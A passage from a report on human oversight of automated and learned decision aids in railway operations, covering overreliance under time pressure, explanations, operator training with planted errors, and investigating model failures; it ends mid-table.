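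Human inspection is also an imperfect standard. Elektroniktidningen's *New York* reports a trial in which phones mounted on subway cars identified 92% of the track defects that inspectors later confirmed. The figure excludes any defects the inspectors missed and does not show how many of the phones' alerts were false.

Some defects are not visible. A commuter train derailed at Toronto's Union Station in February 2026 after screws across nine consecutive ties had come loose, deteriorated or gone missing. According to CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026), the transit agency Metrolinx found that visual inspection could not reliably show how firmly the remaining screws held. The railway would have to test some of the fastenings mechanically, including ones that look sound, because reviewing more pictures would not solve that problem.

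A railway company should also measure some of the parts whose alerts specialists dismiss. Otherwise, the records will list a wrongly dismissed defect as a false alarm, and training on that label may make the next version of the model ignore similar defects. In the invented example, checking a random 5% of the roughly 500 dismissed alerts would mean about 25 site visits. If 2 of the 19 real alerts were among those dismissed, one round of checks would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them, so the company would have to repeat the check over many inspections to learn how often its specialists wrongly dismiss alerts.

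## Experiments on checking automated advice under time pressure

Signallers have far less time than maintenance specialists to decide whether to overrule a system. Those on parts of the British network have worked for decades with automatic route setting (ARS), which uses the timetable to set a route for each train and determines which goes first when trains are late. ARS is conventional software, and the interlocking stops it from setting conflicting routes, so a bad decision usually causes delay rather than a collision. Its use still shows how trained staff supervise a system that is usually right.

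ARS sets a route unless the signaller acts first, and it does not indicate beforehand which route it will set. To prevent a bad decision, the signaller has to predict it, then set a different route or block ARS from that section of track.

### Understanding and intervention in the signal box

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. Each observation covered the same 90 minutes of the late afternoon, and a researcher noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works".

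On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time only watching the screens, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, mostly conversation. The share of time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Traffic does not explain this range, because signallers at the same workstation had nearly identical traffic. One man also intervened at very different rates on two days when everything ran smoothly.

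Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened most at each workstation with those who intervened least. The second group was more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, that it showed them what it was going to do, and that they trusted it. The groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. Everyone agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, and most doubted that it could cope with disruption. Laboratory studies had usually found that reliability and competence mattered most to trust. Understanding may have mattered more here because safety-critical systems are nearly always reliable.

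The researchers grouped the signallers in three ways and compared the groups on 19 statements, making 57 comparisons. About three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, but nine did. The general pattern is therefore probably real, but any single difference could be due to chance, especially with only 13 people in the main comparison.

Nobody tested whether the signallers who claimed to understand ARS could predict what it would do next, or whether the interventions were correct. A signaller who rarely intervenes may know when ARS can be left alone, or may be missing its bad decisions. The signallers who spent most time on other things were also more likely to trust ARS when they were uncertain about one of its routing decisions. This could reflect well-founded confidence or overreliance.

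Ten ARS users interviewed for *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011) also stressed that understanding the system was important and that its behaviour could be hard to predict. They had years to learn how it behaved, but if a railway company retrains a model every few months, some of what its signallers have learned about the old version will be wrong for the new one.

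### What happens when the automation needs help

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson put six experienced London signallers in a simulator. Each worked the same half hour of the timetable three times. Once they set every route by hand, once they could fix a path for all arriving trains to follow, and once they used ARS. After 15 minutes the researchers closed a busy platform. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

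| | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route by hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Fixed paths | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Automatic route setting (ARS) gave the lowest workload both before and after the platform closure, which counts against the common worry that automation helps in quiet periods and hinders in busy ones. But workload also rose most steeply with ARS. Signallers who had been watching passively suddenly had to route trains around the platform themselves and place reminders on the screen to stop ARS from using it. With ARS, they watched passively for an average of about six minutes in each 15-minute half, compared with 22 seconds when they set routes by hand.

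Automatic Route Setting (ARS) becomes less reliable during disruption because its rules don't cover every situation. Operators also have less time during disruption, so they are less able to check the automation when it makes more mistakes. An overall accuracy of 95% could hide this problem if the model's recommendations are right 99% of the time on an ordinary afternoon and 70% of the time when a platform is closed.

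The simulator's score measured punctuality, so the experiment does not show how many of ARS's bad decisions the signallers caught. The sample was also very small, at six people, because the signal box was too short of staff to release more.

### Trials with dispatchers in 2025 and 2026

AI4REALNET is a European project on AI for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary of the project's work to the end of September 2025, reports that it has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. The summary contains no results from railway dispatchers. Schneider (2026) tested a dispatching method that does not use machine learning in five scenarios of Flatland, a railway simulation that AI4REALNET also uses. Dispatchers would be able to inspect the reasons for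 each decision and adjust the method within fixed limits.

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot by the German infrastructure manager DB InfraGO in six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. The program recommends changes to the order of trains or the tracks they use. It finds these changes by mathematical optimisation and passes on a solution only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible one. Machine learning only gives the optimiser hints that help it finish within its 60-second limit. DB InfraGO decided against a purely learned system because it must treat all train companies equally, which would be hard to prove if nobody could explain the decisions.

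In the pilot, the recommendations appear in a separate window. The dispatcher reads one, looks for the trains on the main screen, decides whether the change makes sense and telephones the signaller who will carry it out. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused as a result, especially in stressful situations with many conflicts, which is when the program is meant to help most. The dispatchers may have run out of time to judge the advice, so leaving it unused is not necessarily underreliance.

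The planned remedy is to show each recommendation and its effects on the main screen. The dispatcher can then accept it with a click and send it straight to the signaller, who can also accept or reject it. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* gives 2027 as the target for a fully digital process. Accepting a recommendation will then take much less time, but checking it may not, because the optimiser resolves all the conflicts in an area together, and a change that looks bad at one station may prevent a longer delay at the next. The signaller's approval is also a weaker check than it seems, because the signaller will know that a dispatcher has already agreed.

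DB InfraGO collects anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that show which recommendations dispatchers liked. To measure overreliance, the company would also have to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong and count how many of those the dispatchers accepted.

New automation can also add to the work of people in the control room. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of trains that drive themselves under a driver's supervision. Workload rose for the traffic and network controllers because the information from the automated trains did not fit the existing traffic management system and procedures. ARS had cut workload in the London simulator, but the signallers there had used it for years and it was built into their workstations.

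### Puzzles with a timer on the screen

Railway trials have not yet measured how often hurried staff accept wrong advice, so the best evidence comes from laboratories. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle showed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to treatments. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It always gave a short reason, which was a symptom that followed from the rules and led to the recommended medicine.

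In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw no timer, while others saw two, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red when the 60 seconds ran out, but nothing else happened. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, and one had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. A fourth group got a random mix of the three.

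The table leaves out the mixed group. A second-best medicine counts as half a point in the accuracy score. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timer** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| **Timer** | | | |
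| No AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the advice first, the timer raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, but accuracy fell by only three points because the AI's advice was good enough on average to make up for the reduced checking. If the advice had got worse, people would have made many more mistakes. A railway company that monitored only the share of correct decisions would hardly notice the rise in overreliance.

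Answering first kept overreliance at 44% under pressure but added about 14 seconds per puzzle. The effect may be smaller with experts. Swaroop and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to advice after putting effort into their own decision. They also cite Cao and colleagues, who found that people with less time to revise an answer usually relied on the AI less, presumably because they kept the answer they already had. People under time pressure therefore seem to favour whichever answer comes first.

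A smaller experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Overreliance did not rise significantly when the timer was on. But people who had worked with the timer kept working faster after it was switched off, which makes it difficult to compare the two conditions. If signallers behave in the same way, a busy period could affect how carefully they check advice in the quiet period that follows.

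Participants who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In the main experiment, the half of participants who overrelied less were more accurate with the AI than either the AI alone or people without it, while the other half did not beat both. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the people who overrelied most got 55% right when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The researchers looked for this pattern after the fact, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Personality questionnaires barely predicted overreliance, so a company would have to watch its operators work to find out which of them were prone to it.

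### When explanations increase overreliance, and when they reduce it

People in the alien experiments always got the explanation with the recommendation, so the results do not show what the explanation added. Other experiments separate the two.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer law school admission questions, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were no better than when they saw just the recommendation and a confidence score. An argument for the wrong answer to a logic question can sound convincing, and a reader has to mostly solve the question to find the flaw.

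Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, they followed wrong advice less often if the explanation made the answer easy to check, but not if the explanation was itself hard to read. They also checked more carefully when they could earn more money for the right answer. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice and that designers can change it.

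This fits the heatmap experiments by Colin and colleagues, in which people could spot a mistake at a glance from a highlighted patch of snow but not from a highlighted fox's ear. It may also explain a result in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), where trained workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements on whether products were defective. They did better with an AI that showed heatmaps than with one that gave only its prediction. A worker who knows the product can check the highlighted spot for a defect, which saves the time of searching the whole picture.

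Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments covered tasks as different as mazes and law questions, so their average is weak evidence about any one control-room display. A supplier who claims that explanations will help operators catch errors should therefore have to show it for the display being supplied.

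### Whether an explanation is worth the time it takes

An explanation can help someone in a hurry only if reading it takes less time than working out the answer, and if it looks different when the recommendation is wrong.

Suppose a dispatcher receives 20 recommendations in 20 minutes. Working one out from scratch takes 90 seconds and always gives the right answer, so the dispatcher can work out about 13 and catch about two-thirds of the errors. Reading an explanation takes 15 seconds, so reading all 20 takes five minutes and leaves time to work out only ten. If the explanations expose half of the errors, the dispatcher catches those plus half of the rest, or 75% in total. If they expose only a fifth, the total is 60%, which is worse than ignoring the explanations.

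More generally, let $a$ be the share of recommendations that the operator has time to work out, $r$ the time to read an explanation divided by the time to work out an answer, and $d$ the share of errors that the explanations expose. If there is time to read them all, doing so catches more errors when

$$d + (1-d)(a-r) > a \quad\Rightarrow\quad d > \frac{r}{1-a+r}.$$

In the example, $a$ is 2/3 and $r$ is 1/6, so the explanations must expose more than a third of the errors. If the dispatcher has only ten minutes, $a$ falls to 1/3 and this threshold falls to a fifth. An explanation can therefore be more useful under time pressure, as long as the dispatcher still has time to read it. When the dispatcher has time to work out every answer, $a$ is 1 and the explanations cannot improve the result.

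The calculation leaves out the effect Bansal and colleagues found. A fluent explanation that persuades the dispatcher that a wrong recommendation is right does harm even if it takes no time to read.

### Ten seconds, two minutes and an hour

A person with ten seconds to act can check very little. Signallers in the ARS observations took about eight seconds on average just to make an intervention with the trackerball, and the alien puzzles took around 40 seconds even with advice and a timer. A driver can still compare the output with something already in view, such as the lamp itself. A sentence of explanation or a list of feature scores is useless in that time, and so is a heatmap unless the reader can tell instantly that it highlights the wrong object.

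Two minutes is enough time to judge a small problem independently. People without AI or a timer solved an alien puzzle in 86 seconds, so an operator could give an answer before seeing the model's. Two minutes is also enough time to ask someone else. In the signalling centres, on average, a telephone call lasted 28 seconds and an exchange with the signaller at the next workstation lasted nine seconds. A call to a train crew could provide information that the model never had, and a short explanation is useful if it tells the operator what to ask.

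With an hour for each alert, staff can examine a heatmap properly, compare similar past cases, consult a colleague or send someone to measure the part. But if the specialist in the rail fastenings example had to clear all 519 alerts within an hour, they would have about seven seconds for each and, like the driver, too little time for these checks.

### When checking adds more errors than it removes

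An operator who catches most of a model's errors can still make the overall result worse by overturning correct recommendations. Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations and 95% are right, so 10 are wrong. A hurried operator catches 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves four, but also overturns 5% of the 190 right ones, which adds 9.5 errors on average. The total is 13.5 errors, compared with 10 if the operator had accepted every recommendation.

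The operator removes six errors, so checking reduces the total only if fewer than six of the 190 right recommendations are overturned, or about 3.2%. If $p$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $q$ the share of wrong ones caught and $w$ the share of right ones overturned, the condition is

$$w < \frac{q(1-p)}{p} = \frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.95} \approx 3.2\%.$$

Improving on a model's output by checking it is harder when the model is better. If 99% of the recommendations are right, the operator can overturn only about 0.6% of the right ones before checking does more harm than good. If 80% are right, the limit is 15%. In the alien experiment, 40% of the recommendations were wrong or second-best, so people had many to correct, and those who saw the advice first under time pressure scored 74%, against 70% for the AI alone. The same people might well have lowered the score of a model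 that was right 95% of the time.

Counting errors gives them all the same weight, which is wrong on a railway. If a missed hazard is as bad as 100 needless stops, the result depends on whether the model recommends proceeding or stopping. The table shows two cases with the same operator. In one, the model makes 200 recommendations to proceed, 10 of them wrong because there is a hazard. In the other, it makes 200 recommendations to stop, 10 of them wrong because the line is clear.

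| | Missed hazards | Needless stops | Cost in needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model recommends "proceed"** | | | |
| Accept everything | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check in a hurry | 4 | 9.5 | 409.5 |
| **Model recommends "stop"** | | | |
| Accept everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Check in a hurry | 9.5 | 4 | 954 |

Hurried checking cuts the cost by more than half when the model recommends "proceed" but multiplies it by about 95 when the model recommends "stop". A sensible rule would let operators stop a train on suspicion alone but require an independent check before they overrule a recommendation to stop. The rule needs exceptions for places where stopping is dangerous, such as beside a fire.

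No railway would run a model that missed hazards this often. At these prices, stopping all 200 trains in the first case would cost only 190. With a more realistic model that wrongly recommends "proceed" once in 10,000 times, the same operator would cause about 500 needless stops and catch 0.6 hazards on average, or roughly 830 needless stops per hazard caught. A collision could easily be worse than 830 needless stops, but the operator would see hundreds of false suspicions before a single real one, and both the operator and the managers would have good reason to start trusting the model. To make checking sustainable, the railway has to reduce the 5% rate of needless stops, for instance by giving the operator a quick way to confirm a suspicion before the train stops.

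### From lay participants to railway staff

The 60% and 5% in the example are invented because nobody appears to have published these two figures for signallers or dispatchers using a learned model. Laboratory figures are a poor substitute. Balfe and colleagues point out that laboratory participants know little about the work, use the system too briefly to develop some kinds of trust, and respond to artificial incentives. Participants also often have to turn the automation fully on or fully off, whereas a signaller can overrule ARS at one junction and leave it running everywhere else.

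Some differences between the alien puzzles and railway work should help railway staff. They know things that are not on the screen, such as which driver has just reported a fault, while the puzzles contained all the information participants needed. They can often hold a train while they think. Other differences probably work against them. A model in service would be wrong far less often than the alien AI, and people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. A signaller's shift also lasts much longer than 20 minutes. Experience does not guarantee good checking either, since many data scientists misread feature scores in the study by Kaur and colleagues. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts sometimes behave much like online participants, but do not know whether this holds under time pressure.

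The main result was that people under time pressure rely more heavily on advice they see first. This seems likely to hold for train dispatchers too, because it requires only a shortage of time, but the size of the effect probably differs. An explanation that helps a factory worker inspect a circuit board also may not help a dispatcher judge a change to the order of six trains.

A simulator trial with real staff could supply the missing figures, but it would have to be much larger than previous trials. If signallers catch about 60% of wrong recommendations, researchers need to observe about 92 wrong recommendations to measure that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the trial needs about 1,850 recommendations, which would take some 60 hours at one every two minutes. The six London signallers spent nine hours in the simulator in total.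 If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the trial would take about 300 hours. Researchers could shorten it by planting more errors, but signallers who see a mistake every few minutes will watch more closely than those who see one a week.

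## Training operators and analysis teams

In Q4.1, EPSF asks what training operators and analysis teams need to judge a particular output. Planted errors can train staff as well as test them. For operators, experiments suggest that practising with wrong outputs works better than being warned that they occur. There is less evidence about analysis teams, mostly from investigators' work on conventional software.

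### Experiencing failures instead of hearing about them

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life support system, and later excluded one who ignored the instructions. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, gas flows and recent trends. They also had two smaller tasks to keep up with, and checking took time away from them.

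The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training, the aid then detected all ten faults for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the rest. Students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes, so they learned of any miss they had overlooked.

In the test that followed, the aid handled most of 14 faults correctly but missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

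| | Only warned | Experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were tiny (18% is two people out of 11), but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute to chance. The warned students caught up as soon as the aid had failed once. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found, in *Misuse of automation*, that failures affect people more strongly than good experiences do. On a railway, the first miss might cause a collision or leave a crack undetected for months, so staff need to experience a miss in training.

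Experiencing misses did not help the students catch the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2006, in which trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but did not look harder when the aid was silent. A railway course therefore needs to include every kind of error the model can make, because an operator who has practised only with false alarms may be no better at noticing a missed detection.

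On earlier faults, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Trainees therefore have to practise both carrying out checks and drawing the right conclusions from them.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means removed entirely, since two of the 11 trained students still overlooked each miss. A railway company can expect training to reduce overreliance, but its safety case should not assume that trained operators will catch every error.

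Wrong suggestions from a model can mislead experienced professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

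### Teaching people where a model fails

Operators can't check everything, so they need to know when to doubt a model. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach this with nine examples. People recruited online answered questions about short texts or pressed a button to let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

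For each example, the trainee answered the question and then saw both the correct answer and the AI's. The program then showed two similar cases, one where it was better to rely on the AI and one where it was not. Finally, the trainee wrote a rule in their own words, such as "the AI is bad at politics". After this training, the trainee took a test of 15 questions without feedback. Each answer was scored from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

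The 50 people who had this training scored 58.2 on average, compared with 57.6 for 50 people without it. This is a better result than it looks, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Trained people did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote correct rules. Those 25 scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. This does not prove that the rules caused the difference, because people who write good rules may be better at the task anyway. Another group of 50 saw twice as many examples, with the important words highlighted but without the contrasting pairs, and only 14 of them found the right rules.

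A railway instructor could use the same method with pictures of signals. One pair might show a panel with the sun behind it and the same panel with the sun to one side. Unlike in the experiment, the instructor could read each trainee's rule and correct it before the trainee starts work. Real models are rarely wrong every time on a topic, so a good rule would tell an operator when to check the model's output rather than when to reject it.

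The choice of examples should also depend on the trainees. In computer simulations by Mozannar and colleagues, learners who had seen 30 examples were 6.4 percentage points below the best possible accuracy if the teaching program had data on where they tended to make mistakes on their own, and 13.5 points below it if the program did not. A railway company would therefore benefit from first measuring how well its staff judge the same images without the model.

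### General lessons about AI

A short lesson on how machine learning works takes less work to prepare than examples tailored to one model. Chiang and Yin examined such lessons for lay people in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), and more recent studies of students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but a 2025 experiment it cites found that a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

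Knowing more about AI can also make people overconfident. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested explanations in recruitment software on human resources managers. Managers with high AI literacy were more likely to feel that the explanations helped, but they did worse when researchers tested their understanding of the system. Some explanations made understanding worse. A railway company should therefore not judge a course by asking trainees whether they understood it.

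Nobody knows how long most of these effects last. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies measure accuracy and reliance within a single session. The experiments by Bahner and by Mozannar and their colleagues did the same. Until there is better evidence, any interval between refresher courses is a guess, so a company should retest its staff after a few months to see how much they have retained.

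### A course for operators

EPSF's outline for operators starts with how the algorithm works, but the evidence suggests spending more time on the particular model's errors. The table outlines a possible course and shows how much support each part has.

| Topic | Exercise | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of use | Read the instruments and decide whether conditions are within the authorised limits | Proposal, based on EPSF's requirements |
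| Known failure patterns | Judge contrasting pairs and write a rule | Tested on lay people, with mixed results |
| One explanation format | Predict from the explanation whether the output is right | Inferred from studies of people misreading explanations |
| What to do when in doubt | Carry out the assigned action without further discussion | Proposal |
| Independent check | Use it on wrong outputs and when the model reports nothing | Inferred from tests with students in a process simulation |

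Operators need to know the limits within which a model is meant to be used, stated as a few conditions they can check, such as a minimum visibility or a maximum speed. They should also learn that the model can fail within these limits, or they may treat good conditions as a guarantee that the model is right.

Operators need only one explanation format, because each additional one takes time to learn and read. *Explained, yet misunderstood* warns that offering several explanations at once to suit different users could complicate the display. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misread feature scores even without time pressure. The training exercise should include plausible explanations of wrong outputs. If trainees can't tell these from explanations of correct outputs, the company should remove the explanation from the display instead of adding more training.

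The rule for doubtful outputs should set an action and a deadline, such as a measurement within 24 hours. Managers have to accept the resulting delays. If a supervisor criticises an operator for stopping a train that turned out to be safe, colleagues will become reluctant to stop trains, even if their training taught them to do so when in doubt.

Trainees should carry out the independent check themselves, with the real telephone numbers and the real delay before someone answers. If they find that the check takes four minutes when an operator has only two, the railway needs a different check.

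### Simulator sessions with planted errors

A session could last 90 minutes and include 60 model outputs, eight of them wrong, plus four hazards that the model fails to report. These numbers are untested suggestions. The wrong outputs should include false alarms and misread signals. Some correct outputs should look odd, so that trainees can't do well by rejecting anything unusual. Trainees should not know how many errors to expect, and some sessions should have no errors, because errors will be far rarer in service.

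Trainees can find a hazard the model missed only if the simulator gives them another source of information, such as a call from a driver or a camera at a level crossing. They may also finish the session without knowing they overlooked it, so the instructor should replay each missed detection straight afterwards. The experimenter gave Bahner's students similar feedback.

To score the session, the company needs both the share of wrong outputs that trainees catch, $q$, and the share of right ones that they overturn, $w$. Overreliance is $1-q$ and underreliance is $w$. A trainee who rejects everything has no overreliance at all, so neither figure is enough alone. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones:

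$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(q) - \Phi^{-1}(w),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A value of 0 means that the trainee rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. The table compares two invented courses.

| | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| After course A | 60% | 13% | 1.38 |
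| After course B | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |

Course A and course B both raise the share of errors that trainees catch from 40% to 60%. Course A only makes trainees more suspicious of everything, whereas course B makes them better at recognising errors. A company that measured only overreliance would rate the two courses equally.

Instructors should count "in doubt" verdicts separately. If a trainee marks a wrong output as doubtful and carries out the assigned action, the error causes no harm and counts as caught. If the output was right, the verdict causes a delay. Instructors should also report separately how many missed detections trainees found, since in those cases the model gave no output to accept or reject.

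One session provides little evidence of how well an individual trainee catches errors. A trainee who catches six of ten could have a true detection rate between about 26% and 88%, with 95% confidence. The results are more useful when the company combines them across many trainees to judge the course or the display. To assess individuals, the simulator can record which sources they consult before accepting each output, as Bahner and colleagues did. This gives 60 observations per session instead of a handful.

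The company could also test whether the course works by delaying it for some people. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) has a suitable design. It compares three groups who look for traffic lights in road images with an AI's help: one receives training, one instead sees on-screen advice about when to use the AI, and one receives neither. A railway could use the same comparison to test whether on-screen advice could replace part of the course.

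### What analysis teams need to learn

British rail investigators have already had to learn how to examine software. *Investigating Software Failures* (Brown, 2021), a RAIB inspector's slides for a seminar on accident investigation, lists the barriers they meet. They have nothing physical to observe, and the vocabulary is unfamiliar. They may also have no experience of developing software, no means of testing it independently and no idea where to start with the code. *When Software Goes Wrong* (2021), a podcast by Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board that covers the Cambrian incident, advises people to learn some of the new vocabulary, report even minor software faults and keep historic system data.

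Both are useful teaching material for railway staff, though they deal with conventional software. Reading the code helps even less with a learned model, but investigators can look at images, and a team with a copy of the model can test it thousands of times in an hour.

Brown divides an investigation into three tasks, which would also suit a course:

1. **Understand the architecture.** Trainees draw how data moves from the camera through the model to the brakes or the operator's screen, and mark where the system keeps a record. Brown cautions that manuals describe how a system appears to its users, which may differ from how it works.
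2. **Isolate the fault.** Trainees compare the records to find where the data first went wrong. On the Cambrian lines, the signallers' screen showed the restrictions, but a separate logger and the trains' own logs did not.
3. **Identify the cause.** Trainees change the inputs and observe the result, using the right software version and the conditions known at the time. With conventional software, they can also deliberately break a component to see whether the same failure appears.

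Brown adds that an artificial fault counts as an explanation only if something could have caused it naturally. The same applies to counterfactuals. A program can often change a model's output by altering a few pixels in a way no camera would produce. This shows a weakness in the model but does not explain an accident. Trainees should learn to prefer counterfactuals based on changes that happen on a railway, such as glare, rain or a dirty lens.

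A possible cause must also fit the logged conditions, what users saw at the time and the traces left in the data. Brown warns that another cause might still fit equally well. An instructor could train the team on an event with two plausible causes and records that rule out only one.

For a learned model, the team must also be able to replay the event, test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and compare similar inputs, because a heatmap of one image can't show whether the error was a single case or part of a pattern.

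Not everyone on the team needs all of these skills. A signalling specialist can judge whether an altered image is realistic, and a machine-learning specialist can run the tests. They should practise together before an accident so that they already understand each other's terms when an investigation begins. The authority or investigation bureau also needs its own access to the model, or at least an agreement that lets its staff direct the supplier's tests. Brown notes that all testing of the Cambrian system had to be done by the supplier in a laboratory.

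### Deciding whether to suspend a fleet

The team on call after an accident has to decide before it knows the cause. It can start with a rough estimate of the risk of waiting. Let $n$ be the number of similar situations the fleet will meet before the next test result, $p$ the probability that the model has a recurring fault, and $m$ the share of those situations in which a faulty model would fail. If $n$ is small, the chance of another failure while waiting is about

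$$n \times p \times m.$$

The team can't know precisely how soon a fault will recur, but a rough estimate is enough to judge how urgent it is. A fault in reading an ordinary signal could recur within minutes because trains pass thousands of them a day. A fault involving a rare type of panel gives the team more time, and the railway may be able to keep trains away from those panels.

An exercise could give the team two hours and the records of an invented accident. The model should be at fault in half of the exercises, and something else, such as a brake defect, in the rest. The instructor would count how often teams suspend the model needlessly and how often they fail to suspend it when they should, just as with overreliance and underreliance for operators. This is also a proposal that a company would need to try out.

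### One event, two roles

In this invented event, a driverless regional train brakes in mist because its model has detected a person on the track. It stops safely, and a remote operator, who sees the line only through the train's camera, then has to decide whether the train can continue.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model now reports "clear" with a score of 0.96 and recommends proceeding. The operator looks at the video before reading the recommendation, and sees only mist and an empty track. |
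| 1 | The operator checks the scope of use. Visibility is 180 metres, and the authorised minimum is 150 metres. |
| 2 | The operator marks the output "in doubt", because the model reported a person and nobody saw that person leave. The train stays where it is, and the signaller stops traffic on the other track. |
| 3 | The operator asks the signaller to look through a separate camera at the nearby level crossing. |
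| 5 | The signaller sees someone lying between the rails and calls the emergency services. The operator locks the train's brakes. |
| 7 | The operator saves the recording and notes the time, the verdict and what was on the screen. |
| 10 | The duty manager calls the analysis team. |

At minute 0, the video matched the model's output, but both relied on the same camera. The crossing camera was independent of the train, though it might have been too far away or pointed in the wrong direction. If it had shown nothing, the rule should have kept the train stopped until someone could look at the track.

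That evening, the team reruns the stored images on another computer and gets the same result, so a hardware fault on the train is unlikely. The lens was also clean. The fleet's 40 trains together meet a person on the track about once every ten days. The team needs two days for its first tests, so $n$ is 0.2. If it puts $p$ at 50% and $m$ at one in three, the chance that a train misses another person in that time is about 3%. The team considers this far too high and suspends driverless operation on all 40 trains. Some run with drivers, and the rest stay in the depot.

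On day 1, the team replays the whole sequence of images. The model gave the person a score of 0.61 while they were standing. After they fell, the model still proposed a box around them, but the score dropped to 0.24, below the reporting threshold of 0.3, so the software discarded the box.

On day 2, the team makes a heatmap for the discarded box. The strongest colour is on the person's coat. Covering the coat lowers the score from 0.24 to 0.05, but covering equally large patches of ballast barely changes it. The heatmap therefore seems faithful, but it doesn't explain why the score was so low.

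On day 3, the team compares similar inputs. It counts how often the model reports the person in 200 test images, 50 for each combination of posture and weather.

| | Clear air | Mist |
|---|---|---|
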